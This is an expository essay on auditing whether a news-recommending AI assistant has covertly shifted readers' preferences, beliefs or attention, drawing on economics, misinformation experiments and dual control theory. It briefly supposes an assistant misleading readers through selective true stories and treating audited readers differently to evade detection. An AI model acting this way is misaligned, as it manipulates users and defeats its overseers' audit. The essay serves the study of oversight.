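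If s and the influence bound use the same units, the change in the first explanation exceeds the limit of 0.5, and the other two explanations involve no change of preference. A fall in w from 2 to 0.31 would also fit the data, and that is a change of preference too, close to the x₂ of earlier examples. A mixture would fit as well, such as a rise of 0.28 in liking and 0.14 in belief, with the reader noticing the serious story 83% of the time.

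Economists have long known about this problem. Caplin's *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016) starts from a 1960 observation by Block and Marschak and explains that standard choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive. Separating preferences from planning is a different problem, because here the reader turns values into choices in the same way throughout.

### Why choices do not separate beliefs from values

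Even a large number of choices won't reveal the reader's beliefs, because what a person gets out of an option can depend on which state of the world is true. Economists call this state-dependent utility. In the model, the sensational story is worth 3 to the reader if it is accurate and 1 if it isn't. If she thinks it has a 40% chance of being accurate, its expected value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. A second reader thinks the same story has an 80% chance of being accurate but would rather it were invented, so it is worth 1.5 to her if it is accurate and 3 if it isn't. Its expected value to her is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3, which is also 1.8. The two readers therefore make the same choices, even though their beliefs and preferences differ.

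If a reader's choices fit a belief p in the accurate case, they also fit any other belief q, as long as neither is 0 or 1. Multiplying the value of everything the reader could get in the accurate case by p/q, and everything in the inaccurate case by (1 − p)/(1 − q), keeps all expected values the same, so all choices stay the same too.

An auditor could try to measure the reader's belief by asking them to bet on whether a fact-checker will confirm the story. Because the rescaling applies to money as well, the bet reveals the belief only if a euro is worth as much to the reader when the story is true as when it is false. That assumption seems safe for a news story, but it wouldn't be for a bet on whether the reader will fall seriously ill, and the auditor can't test it using the bets alone.

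Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or turns it down. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and researchers have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who wants as much money as possible and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs, and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With $12 to divide, their best offers are:

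| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from zero to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from zero to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. Offers of $6 are therefore weak evidence of how much people value fairness.

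Economists usually solve this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. For the news assistant, the auditor would look up how often sensational stories are accurate and assume that readers know this figure. Manski finds such assumptions often "implausible in the extreme", since ordinary people would have to solve inference problems that economists themselves can't agree on. A wrong assumption can also reverse the conclusion. In one model of how students decide whether to stay in education, a researcher who wrongly assumes that students consider their own ability when predicting their earnings may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, an auditor who wrongly assumes that readers know which stories are false may conclude that they don't care about accuracy.

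Manski proposes asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities, such as the percent chance that a story is accurate. Economists have asked such questions in surveys since the early 1990s, on topics including job loss, income and crime. Manski suggests accepting a range from people who can't settle on one number. His later review covers work questioning whether people have well-defined probabilities and report them accurately.

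An audit can work despite a good deal of such error. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, surveying 1,000 readers in each group gives a margin of error under 0.03 on the difference in average belief, far less than the 0.42 that the second explanation requires. Vagueness and rounding also matter less if they are the same in both groups. Since answering may affect later choices, the auditor should ask readers who are not about to make the choice.

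### Correcting a belief to see what follows

Asking people what they believe shows whether their beliefs have changed, but not whether that change explains their choices. To test this, the auditor can change the belief and see whether the choices change with it.

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In the first, about 4,200 people read either an article about birdwatching or one about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, which for some readers included a fact-check citing official statistics. Among Trump's supporters in one of the two samples, the average belief about how crime had changed fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more crime, but their opinion of Trump did not change significantly. In the second experiment, on the night of a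 televised debate, a fact-check about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio also corrected supporters' beliefs. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to think that Trump had won the debate, but their voting intentions were the same.

So beliefs can change without a matching change in attitudes, at least over a few days and for a famous candidate people had already made up their minds about. But the null result is imprecise. In that first sample, supporters' favourability fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.27, so a real drop of a third of a point is possible.

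For the news assistant, the auditor could show a random half of its readers how often a fact-checker has confirmed the sensational outlet's stories. Suppose this lowers their belief from 0.82 to 0.60. If belief explains the change in choices, x should fall by 2 × 0.22 = 0.44, and the share opening the sensational story should fall from 70% to 60%. If the share stays at 70%, the auditor should consider liking or attention as the explanation. The auditor also needs w to convert beliefs into choices, and can estimate it by dividing the fall in x by the fall in belief. If the share does fall to 60%, the estimate is 0.44 / 0.22 = 2.

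This assumes that the correction affects choices only through the one belief, but Nyhan and colleagues' results make that doubtful. Trump's supporters accepted the corrected figures, but the fact-check also lowered their rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics, from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. A reader who learns that a favourite outlet is unreliable might likewise trust the fact-checker less, along with the serious newspapers that agree with it. The auditor should therefore ask about both stories after the correction.

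If choices revert when the belief does, belief was probably the cause. But even if they don't revert, a change of belief may have started the process. For example, someone who began reading crime stories because they seemed reliable may now enjoy them for their own sake. The change of belief has then led to a change of preference, which should count towards the limit.

### Options that readers never noticed

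The third explanation concerns the reader's consideration set, which is the available options that the reader notices and weighs. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) points out that the classical model of random choice does not identify preferences when people consider only some of their options.

One way to separate preferences from attention is to remove an option and see whether the choice changes. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) show how to sometimes deduce both from choices. They assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else the person notices. Suppose a reader who sees crime, science and politics stories opens the crime story, but opens the science story when the politics story is missing. If the reader had overlooked the politics story, removing it would have made no difference. So the reader noticed the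 politics story and preferred the crime story to it.

This method works only when a reader's choices are inconsistent. A reader who opens the crime story whatever else is on the page may love crime stories or may never look past the first headline, and removing other stories will not show which. The method also assumes that people choose without error. If clicks are noisy, the auditor would need to test each version of the page many times.

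Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, instead infer attention from how people respond to price changes. If people consider every option, then in standard models raising the price of their usual option by $100 has the same effect on switching as cutting the price of all its rivals by $100. People who ignore the rivals will not respond to the cut, but the increase may prompt them to look at alternatives. The size of the difference between the two effects shows how many people were paying attention. In a laboratory test, participants chose from subsets of ten goods, and the method used only their choices to recover how often each good had been available. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied it to American prescription drug insurance, where more than 90% of people keep their plan from year to year, and concluded that much of this was due to inattention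 rather than satisfaction with the plan.

The news assistant illustrates this clue. Readers look past the sensational lead story on 60% of mornings and then choose the serious story half the time, so the serious story's share is 30%. If the auditor makes the serious story more attractive by 0.5, its share rises to 0.6 × 62%, or 37%. If the auditor instead makes the lead story less attractive by 0.5, and readers then look further on 70% of mornings, the share rises to 0.7 × 62%, or 44%. Fully attentive readers would have responded equally to both changes.

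But if readers look further on 60% of mornings whatever the lead story is like, both changes give 37% and the clue disappears. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that this problem is general. When consideration sets are stable, one can always construct a population that considers everything and makes the same choices, by giving the ignored options lower values than the considered ones. Symmetry is therefore not conclusive, and neither is asymmetry, which they show can also arise among fully attentive people if their choices depend on income. (Limited reading time might have the same effect on news readers.)

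This ambiguity is harmless for Bhattacharya and Martin's purpose. They prove that an economist can calculate how much a price change hurts consumers without knowing what those consumers considered, as long as consideration stays the same. The ambiguity is a problem for an influence audit, which has to determine whether the preference changed, because the fully attentive population has different preferences.

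Their paper does contain a way to distinguish between these explanations. If an option becomes so attractive that nearly everyone who notices it will take it, the share who take it is roughly the share who notice it. The auditor could offer readers a few euros to open the serious story, and mention the offer only in the small print beneath its headline. If 60% of readers collect the money, about 40% are not seeing the headline. The offer must not make the headline more conspicuous, or it will change the attention it is meant to measure.

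The most direct method is to make sure readers see every option, for example by having them read each headline aloud or rate it before choosing. If the share opening the sensational story then falls from 70% to 50%, attention caused the difference.

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, used a task of this type to separate preference, belief and attention in a single experiment, though the attention was to a feature, accuracy, and not to an option. In an earlier experiment, they had found that Americans were willing to share 37.4% of false headlines that suited their politics, while other participants judged only 18.2% of these headlines accurate. Most participants said that sharing only accurate news was important to them, so the gap may not reflect a preference for partisanship over truth.

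Pennycook and colleagues asked 710 people whether they would share various headlines, and had some of them rate each headline's accuracy immediately beforehand. When people rated accuracy first, 51% of the sharing of false headlines disappeared, and the researchers attribute that portion to inattention. Another 33% came from people who believed the headline, and only 16% from people who had just rated it inaccurate and would share it anyway. An auditor who read decisions to share false headlines as preferences for sharing false content would have been wrong about most of them.

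The 51% may be too high. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* argues that question wording, rather than inattention, could explain such results. People who have just called a headline false may also be embarrassed to say they would share it. However, Pennycook and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect outside the survey. They messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to untrustworthy sites and asked each to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, without asking about sharing. Over the next day, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 2% to 5%, depending on the calculation method.

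### A biased reader or a different world

Beliefs come from experience, and people can misperceive their experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can detect such a misperception from a person's actions alone.

Their model is a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a user picks one of several options and gets a success or a failure. For a news reader, the options might be types of story, and a success might be a story that was worth reading. The user doesn't know how often each option succeeds, but updates their beliefs about this after every round. They draw a random guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest guess, a rule called Thompson sampling. The observer sees which options the user picks, but not the outcomes or how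 the user perceives them.

The first kind of bias is fixed. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the user therefore experiences success at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, and four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. To the biased user, they seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user in a world where these apparent rates are the true ones would produce exactly the same pattern of actions, however long the record. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they choose in the same way in the first round. Whatever they pick, they are equally likely to record a success, so their beliefs have the same distribution in every later round. An observer who starts out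 thinking there is a 50% chance of bias will therefore still think so after any number of rounds.

The simulations gave the same result. Three classification methods, including the best possible one, were right 50.0% of the time (±0.3 points) on records of up to 800 choices. This held even when the bias was strong enough to make the worst option seem the best (u = 0.3 and v = 0.8). An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart. An auditor who knows from fact-checkers how reliable each type of story is would have some of that information.

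The second kind is confirmation bias, in which the more a user expects an option to succeed, the more likely they are to mistake its failure for a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck forever on an inferior option. In a simulation, 4,000 biased users chose among four options with success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%. They initially favoured the first, and 1,824 of them were stuck on it over 1,000 rounds. Compared with always picking the best option, biased users lost on average 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

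An observer can expose this bias by making one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias carries on as if it were succeeding. In the simulations, 16 rounds were enough to classify users with 95% accuracy when the observer also made them keep choosing that option. Waiting for users to choose it themselves took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1. The theoretical guarantee is very conservative, requiring 260 rounds. When the bias was weaker, waiting did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

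Imposed failures do not reveal every fixed bias. A reader who recognises every bad story but overlooks a quarter of the good ones (u = 0.75, v = 0) responds to a run of bad stories as an unbiased reader would, because bad stories look bad to both. If v is above zero, the two readers respond differently, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out which interventions would identify the bias, or whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. Their impossibility proof covers only fixed biases, and their proof that users get stuck does not show whether an observer could tell why.

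The model leaves out a good deal that matters to an audit. Success rates never change, all users follow the same rule, and the researchers tested no human users. They mention that real choices may instead reflect habits, strategic behaviour or changing goals, and changing goals are what an influence audit is looking for. More fundamentally, every user in the model wants successes, so a user who persists through a run of failures must be misperceiving them. A real reader who keeps opening crime stories after ten of them have proved false may have confirmation bias, or may simply not care whether crime stories are true. To tell which, the auditor would have to ask how many of the ten the reader thinks were accurate. (Imposing failures on people also has costs, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.)

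### How sharp the distinction is

All these tools treat a reader's beliefs and preferences as separate. Often they are, but many preferences rest on beliefs. Someone may read crime news because they think it keeps them safe. If they learn that it doesn't and stop reading, it isn't obvious whether their preference has changed.

Manski notes that economists who study uncertain choices usually use "preferences" to mean preferences over outcomes, such as being safe, while decision theorists often mean preferences over actions, such as reading crime news. This reader's preference over actions has changed, but their preference over outcomes has not. However, somebody has to decide what counts as an outcome. Perhaps the reader wants safety only because they believe that their children depend on them. If the auditor keeps tracing preferences back to such reasons, almost any change will count as a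 change of belief about how to achieve a few basic ends, and a limit on changing preferences would forbid almost nothing.

Some changes are hard to classify as a change in preference or a change in belief. A reader who becomes convinced that following the news is a civic duty has gained what seems like a belief, but no fact-checker could confirm or refute it. Changes in attention can be just as hard to classify. Pennycook and colleagues' participants cared about accuracy when reminded of it. If an assistant made readers permanently stop thinking about accuracy, they would behave like people who had stopped caring about it, and only a reminder would show the difference.

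A workable rule is to treat something as a belief if evidence could settle it and the auditor can ask about it. If an effect goes away once people have seen everything, the cause is treated as attention. Whatever remains counts as preference. Because preference is defined partly by what is left over, the limit should list the beliefs that the auditor will measure. If the list omits a belief, such as the reader's view of how dangerous their street is, a change in that belief will look like a change in preference.

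### Whether the limit should cover beliefs

A limit on preference changes alone would not catch an assistant that falsely persuades readers that sensational stories are reliable, even though this changes their choices as much as giving them a taste for sensation would. But a cap on the size of belief changes would bring back the earlier problem of penalising an assistant for informing people. Kanwal and Tran's list of properties that changes in people's values should have includes "epistemically grounded" and "bounded against manipulation" as separate items, which suggests two rules instead of one.

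The rule for beliefs could limit increases in error instead of limiting all change. If 45% of the sensational stories are accurate, readers' earlier estimate of 40% was off by 5 points, and their current estimate of 82% is off by 37. A rule that the assistant must not increase the average error by more than, say, 5 points would catch this change and allow any change towards the truth. The rule requires a known answer, so it can't cover contested questions. It should also cover general beliefs, such as whether crime is rising, because an assistant could mislead readers about those by choosing which true stories to show.

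Attention needs a third rule, because choosing what people notice is an assistant's job and a ban on influencing attention would make no sense. A minimum might make sense. For example, the rule could require that readers notice the serious story on at least 80% of the mornings when one is available. Alternatively, the earlier limit on responses in fixed contexts would cover liking, belief and attention together, without distinguishing between them.

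### A battery of tests

With the tools above, the auditor can return to the readers who open the sensational story 70% of the time. At the end of week twelve, the auditor assigns readers at random to one of five tasks, because doing one task could affect the next:

1. Choose between the two stories on an ordinary page.
2. Read both headlines, then choose.
3. Read both headlines and learn that a trusted fact-checker has confirmed both stories, then choose.
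4. State the chance that the sensational story is accurate, without choosing.
5. Choose on an ordinary page where the small print under the serious headline offers a payment for opening it.

The comparison group does the same tasks. In the invented model, each possible cause produces a different pattern. The first three columns show the share of people who choose the sensational story.

| What has changed | Ordinary page | Both read | Both read and confirmed | Stated chance of accuracy | Take the payment |
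|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 73% | 40% | 100% |
| Liking for sensation up 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 86% | 40% | 100% |
| Weight on accuracy down from 2 to 0.31 | 70% | 70% | 73% | 40% | 100% |
| Belief in accuracy up 0.42 | 70% | 70% | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| Serious story noticed 60% of the time | 70% | 50% | 73% | 40% | 60% |

In the third task, accuracy gives readers no reason to prefer either story, so their choice reflects how much they like sensation. Readers who care less about accuracy make the same choices in every task as readers who trust the sensational story more. Only their stated beliefs distinguish the two groups, which illustrates Manski's point that choice data alone can't separate preferences from beliefs.

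Real results will be harder to interpret. Some readers will not believe the fact-checker, so the auditor should ask a sample of readers afterwards whether they did. Weber points out in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that a researcher's description of a choice always leaves out details. Readers may fill these in by assuming, for example, that a confirmed crime story is also important. This matters less if both groups make the same assumption, but the assistant may have influenced that assumption too.

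The battery can also separate changes that occur together. For the mixture described at the start, with small changes in liking, belief and attention, the results would be 70% on the ordinary page, 64% with both headlines read, 78% with both stories confirmed, and a stated chance of 54%. The drop from 70% to 64% is due to attention. The 78% in the third task corresponds to an x of 1.28, so liking has risen by 0.28. A shift of 0.56 remains in the second task. Liking accounts for half of it, and the 14-point rise in belief, times the weight of 2, accounts for the other 0.28, so the weight on accuracy has not changed. With 1,000 readers per task in each group, the margin of error on the change in liking is about 0.2. The auditor could just rule out a breach of the 0.5 limit, though the ordinary page alone had suggested a shift of 0.85.

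## Choosing probes that inform without shifting the person

Each task in that battery is a probe, something an auditor presents to learn about the person, but it could also change the person a little. A fact-check may leave a reader more interested in accuracy, and paying a reader to open the serious story may start a habit.

Avoiding probes altogether also carries a risk, because the assistant could breach its limit undetected. If two possible worlds produce the same record, but the assistant has breached its limit in only one, more passive data cannot show which world is the real one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any method of reading the record is then wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Reliable statements from the person, interventions or well-founded assumptions can distinguish the two worlds, but obtaining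 such statements or intervening usually requires a probe.

### Inputs with two jobs

In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control, in which one input both moves a system and reveals something about it. In *On a class of dual control learning systems*, Feldbaum (1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions, taken to learn, with directive actions, which bring the system to a required state. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) explains that the best combination is generally too hard to compute, so engineers instead asked when trial actions bring no benefit.

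Bar-Shalom and Tse gave the standard answer in 1974. An input has a dual effect if it changes how accurately the controller will know the state, as well as changing the state itself. Without a dual effect, in linear systems with a quadratic cost, the controller can treat its estimate as the truth and lose nothing. (Derpich and Yüksel later showed that this is sometimes also true with a dual effect.)

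The news assistant as first described has no dual effect. Clicks equal the reader's liking for sensational stories plus noise of a constant size, so if the auditor knows how far the stories push the reader, pushing harder moves the reader without making the clicks more informative. Corva shows that a small change to this setup creates a dual effect. If the variance of the noise is 1 + x², where x is the state, moving x from 0 to 2 raises the variance from 1 to 5 and reduces the information from one reading in Corva's example from 0.55 units to 0.17. An auditor would need five readings at x = 2 to match one at x = 0, so it is better to ask people when they can answer precisely.

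### When the recommendation decides what the reaction shows

With recommendations, the dual effect arises even if the noise is constant, because people can only react to what they see. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, analyse a more general version of the model used earlier for logs of recommendations and responses:

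x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C(u(t)) x(t) + z(t)

C(u) = C₀ + u₁C₁ + … + u_pC_p

Here w and z are noise, and C(u) determines which preferences the reaction y depends on. C₀ is the part of the measurement that stays the same whatever the system recommends. Engineers call such observations bilinear because they depend on the product of the input and the state.

The usual way to track a hidden state is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate and the variance of its error and updates both after every reading. For a single preference, the error variance S follows

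S(t+1) = A² / (1/S(t) + C(u)²/N) + W

where N is the variance of the reading's noise and W is the variance of the week's other influences on the person. In an ordinary linear system C is fixed, so an engineer can calculate every future S in advance. Here S depends on the inputs.

Suppose the preference is an interest in gardening, C(u) is simply u, the amount of gardening coverage, and A = 0.9, S = 1, N = 0.09 and W = 0.01. The standard error of next week's estimate is then 0.91 if the assistant shows no gardening stories, 0.47 if u is 0.5 and 0.28 if u is 1. The filter is the best possible estimator in all three cases, but its observations contain less information about the preference when u is small.

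### Why estimating first and acting second fails

Controllers usually follow the separation principle, which means finding the best estimate of the state and then acting as if it were true. In the problem Sattar and colleagues study, the controller has to keep the state near a target without using large inputs, so it minimizes a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared inputs. With ordinary linear measurements, the best input is a fixed multiple of the estimate.

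With bilinear observations, that rule is still optimal at the last step, because no later decision can use what the reading reveals. One step earlier, and for a single hidden quantity, the part of the cost that depends on the input is

αu² + 2βx̂u + γ/(C(u)² + κ)

where x̂ is the estimate and the Greek letters are constants. The first two terms are the ordinary ones and are lowest at u = −βx̂/α, the standard controller's choice. The third is the price of steering badly later because the reading was poor. It is highest when C(u) = 0, since the reading is then pure noise.

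These two inputs can coincide. If they do, and the sensor's noise is small compared with the uncertainty about the state, the standard controller's choice is a local maximum of the cost, so any small change in the input would lower it. With the parameters of Sattar and colleagues' one-dimensional simulation, the standard input is −0.05, and when it coincides with the blind spot the expression above comes to 0.65. Moving the input to either −0.25 or 0.14 lowers it to 0.20. Both work equally well because the improvement comes from moving away from the blind spot, in either direction. When the blind spot is far from the standard input, the standard controller does well.

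A worse failure occurs if C₀ is zero and the controller initially estimates that the state is exactly on target. It then applies no input, so the reading contains no information and the estimate doesn't change. The controller therefore never acts, even if the true state is growing exponentially. A recommender that shows gardening stories in proportion to a reader's estimated interest has the same problem once the estimate is zero. Starting from a random estimate may prevent this.

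A 2026 tutorial by Sattar and colleagues gives an example that is even more relevant to an audit. The system has one input that moves the state without revealing it and another that reveals the state without moving it, which makes the second an ideal probe. But the second input takes a little effort and brings the state no closer to the target, so the standard controller never uses it and gets no information about the state.

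An assistant trained to leave people alone is especially prone to this, because a penalty on pushing readers favours small inputs, and small inputs can make reactions uninformative. In one 100-step simulation in the 2025 paper, the standard controller's inputs shrank towards zero near the end, and its estimates then went badly wrong. An auditor of the news assistant needs good estimates at the end of the period.

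### A channel that always works

A simple safeguard is to have one measurement channel that works whatever the system does and whose readings over time are enough to determine the whole state. The estimation error then stays bounded for every possible series of inputs, and the other channels can only reduce it further. For the news assistant, this channel could be a questionnaire from an outside body, with the same items whatever stories the reader has seen.

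Sattar and colleagues state a broader condition, which is too weak as written. It removes from C₀ any part that is a combination of C₁ to C_p, and requires the remainder alone to make the state observable. For example, a system of two preferences with the readings (1 + u)x₁ and (1 − u)x₂ meets the condition, but a constant input of 1 reduces the second reading to zero. If x₂ tends to grow by a tenth each week, the error in its estimate then grows without limit. An auditor should therefore insist on a channel that the inputs do not affect.

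A bounded error can also be too large to be useful. If a preference keeps nine tenths of its value each week and other influences on it have a standard deviation of 0.2 a week, the 95% margin of error never exceeds 0.90 in the long run, even with no readings. That is too large for checking a limit of 0.5. Asking one question a week, with an error of 0.3, reduces the margin to 0.39, provided the questions do not change the reader.

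### Planning for what the next reading will show

Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, propose a controller that takes the value of learning into account. It plans over the estimate and its error variance together. Engineers call this pair a "belief state", though it has nothing to do with what a person believes. The controller repeats three steps:

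1. It searches for the series of upcoming inputs with the lowest predicted cost, where the cost includes the estimation error as well as the estimated distance from the target. To keep this manageable, it assumes that every future reading will equal its expected value.
2. It applies only the first of those inputs.
3. It takes the reading, updates the estimate and the error variance with the Kalman filter, and plans again.

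Choi and colleagues compared this planner with the standard controller on two simulated systems, each with six hidden quantities and three inputs. One had randomly generated equations, and the other consisted of three identical moving parts, each with a position and a speed. The table gives average costs over ten trials of 300 steps.

| System | Controller | Cost of the state | Cost of the inputs | Total |
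|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 124.67 | 2.38 | 127.05 |
| Random | Planner | 87.06 | 18.57 | 105.64 |
| Moving parts | Standard | 876.22 | 53.93 | 930.15 |
| Moving parts | Planner | 422.64 | 146.30 | 568.94 |

The planner reduced the total cost by 16.9% in the first system and 38.8% in the second. Its input cost was nearly eight times as large in the first system and almost three times as large in the second, although Choi and colleagues describe it as slightly larger. The planner gains more information by applying larger inputs, which is a serious drawback if the system is a person.

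These gains came in favourable conditions, with a very weak fixed channel, disturbances that fade slowly and a low penalty on inputs. They shrank when Choi and colleagues strengthened the fixed channel, made the dynamics more stable or raised the penalty. So an auditor with a good questionnaire has less need for this kind of planning. All the tests used synthetic systems whose equations the controllers knew exactly, whereas an auditor would have to estimate them from logs. The planner is also not guaranteed to keep a system stable, which Sattar and colleagues' tutorial lists as an open problem.

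An auditor could not use the planner as it stands, because the planner is designed to bring the state to a target, and an auditor wants to leave the person where they are. An auditor's version would keep the penalty for estimation error, drop the penalty for distance from a target, and add a penalty for the shift each probe causes, Bu. Choi and colleagues do not test such a version.

### How many questions to ask

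The conflict is easiest to see with questions about x₂, the weight that a reader puts on being informed. Suppose that each question measures x₂ with a standard error of 0.3 and may shift it by up to 0.05, which is close to the average effect in the health trials described earlier. After n questions, the worst-case shift is 0.05n. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.3/√n, or 0.588/√n. Together they show how far the reader could be from the baseline even if the estimate is exactly on it:

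0.05n + 0.588/√n

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for questions that may each shift x₂ by 0.1.

| Questions | 95% margin of error | Total, shift of 0.05 each | Total, shift of 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.37 |

With a shift of 0.05 per question, the total is lowest at three questions (0.489, against 0.494 at four), just inside the limit of 0.5. With a shift of 0.1 per question, the lowest total is 0.62, so the limit can't be checked for one reader with any number of questions.

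Even the first case has little practical use. A total of 0.49 leaves a tolerance of 0.01, so the reader passes only if the estimate is within 0.01 of the baseline. The estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so a reader whom the assistant has not influenced would pass about one time in twenty.

Some of the calculation's simplifications are too pessimistic. It assumes that every question shifts the reader in the same direction by the maximum amount and that none of the shift fades. It also adds the whole shift to the error, although the early answers come before most of the shift has happened. The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the auditor knows the baseline exactly, that the questions do not change how the reader responds to the assistant, and that the errors are independent. If a reader overstates their concern for accuracy in every answer, asking more questions won't average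 that out.

The formula implies that reducing the error should come before reducing the shift per question. If we ignore that n must be a whole number, the lowest possible total is proportional to the cube root of the shift per question and to the cube root of the *square* of the error, so the same percentage cut in the error lowers the total more. In the case where no number of questions is enough, halving the shift lowers the best total from 0.62 to 0.49, while halving the error to 0.15 lowers it to 0.39 and takes only one question.

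Methods that choose each question based on previous answers can help. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes one that selects questions expected to greatly reduce the uncertainty of its estimates. An auditor using such a method would also need to penalize each question for how much it might shift the person, since the most informative question could also cause the largest shift.

Another approach is to make people's answers easier to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of a driving game with fixed scoring. The researchers wanted the answers to match the rule that a learning algorithm assumes people follow, such as preferring the stretch with more points. Showing people the relevant figures or training them in the rule worked well, but rewording the question worked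 only for some rules. People trained in one of the rules did not follow it at all on a new task, perhaps because of fatigue.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In a game, they can reasonably claim to do this because the scoring rule stays the same. News readers have no such rule, so an auditor who trained them to answer consistently couldn't be sure that the training had left their preferences unchanged.

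### Ways round the conflict

The conflict largely disappears if the limit applies to the average reader, because the auditor can ask a small sample one question each. Suppose x₂ has a standard deviation of 1 across readers and the auditor asks 1,000 readers out of a million. The margin of error on the average is about 0.06. Even if the question shifts x₂ by 0.1, the total error is only about 0.16, and the other 999,000 readers never see the question. The auditor should draw the sample at random and keep it secret, so that the assistant cannot treat those readers differently. Separate limits for groups of readers require a sample from each group, and no sample can show whether a particular reader has been moved too far.

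Passive channels do not shift people, because they add nothing to what people would have seen anyway. For example, some of the assistant's readers may also visit a newspaper's public front page, which is the same for everyone. With their consent, an auditor could log what they open there. This works whatever the assistant recommends. But it covers only the preferences that affect choices on that page, and people who still visit newspapers' front pages may not be typical.

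A third option is to use probes whose shifts cancel. Suppose x is a reader's leaning on some policy, and the auditor shows them an article for it (u = 1) or against it (u = −1) and asks for a rating. Supporters rate the first article highly and the second poorly, so the rating is roughly ux plus noise. In the Kalman filter's formula, the information in a rating depends on the square of C(u), which is u here, so both articles are equally informative. Their effects on the reader, Bu, have opposite signs. If the first article shifts the reader by 0.05 and 0.045 of that remains a week later, a second article that shifts them by −0.045 returns them to where they would have been without either article.

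If cancellation removes nine tenths of the shift, each probe shifts the reader by 0.005 instead of 0.05. With the same error of 0.3, the lowest total is then 0.23, at about sixteen probes, and checking individual readers may become feasible. But people may not respond equally to both articles. A reader who already supports the policy may be moved by the article in favour and dismiss the other, so each pair would push them further towards support. The auditor can also randomise which article each reader sees. If the two articles cause equally large shifts, these cancel in the average across readers, but each reader is still shifted.

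When shifts fade, measuring the starting point has little lasting effect on the person, unless the assistant responds to the shift and keeps it going. If readers keep nine tenths of any shift from week to week, two questions before week one that shift x₂ by 0.1 each leave only 0.06 of the 0.2 by week twelve. Shifts caused by questions in week twelve have no time to fade before the auditor reads the answers, although about half of each shift is gone seven weeks later.

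Probes can also be rare. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), a controller that does not know the effect of its own inputs does nothing for the first three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the effect. Similarly, an auditor could rely on passive data while the estimate is clearly within or clearly outside the limit, and ask questions only when the answer could change the verdict.

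### Probes that deceive or impose losses

Some of the most informative probes involve telling people something false. In one task from the earlier battery, the auditor tells readers that a fact-checker has confirmed both stories, and could easily do so with stories that nobody has checked. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called Epistemic Integrity that rules this out. A system must not increase the expected error over time in beliefs that influence how preferences form. They wrote it for AI systems, but it would be odd to hold an auditor to a lower standard. The auditor can satisfy it by using stories that a fact-checker has confirmed, which limits the choice of stories but doesn't weaken the test.

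Telling people the truth afterwards is a weaker safeguard, because a reader who has believed a false story for a week may have formed a preference that remains after the correction. An auditor who deceives readers to find out whether an assistant has covertly influenced them has also influenced them covertly, which the audit is supposed to prevent.

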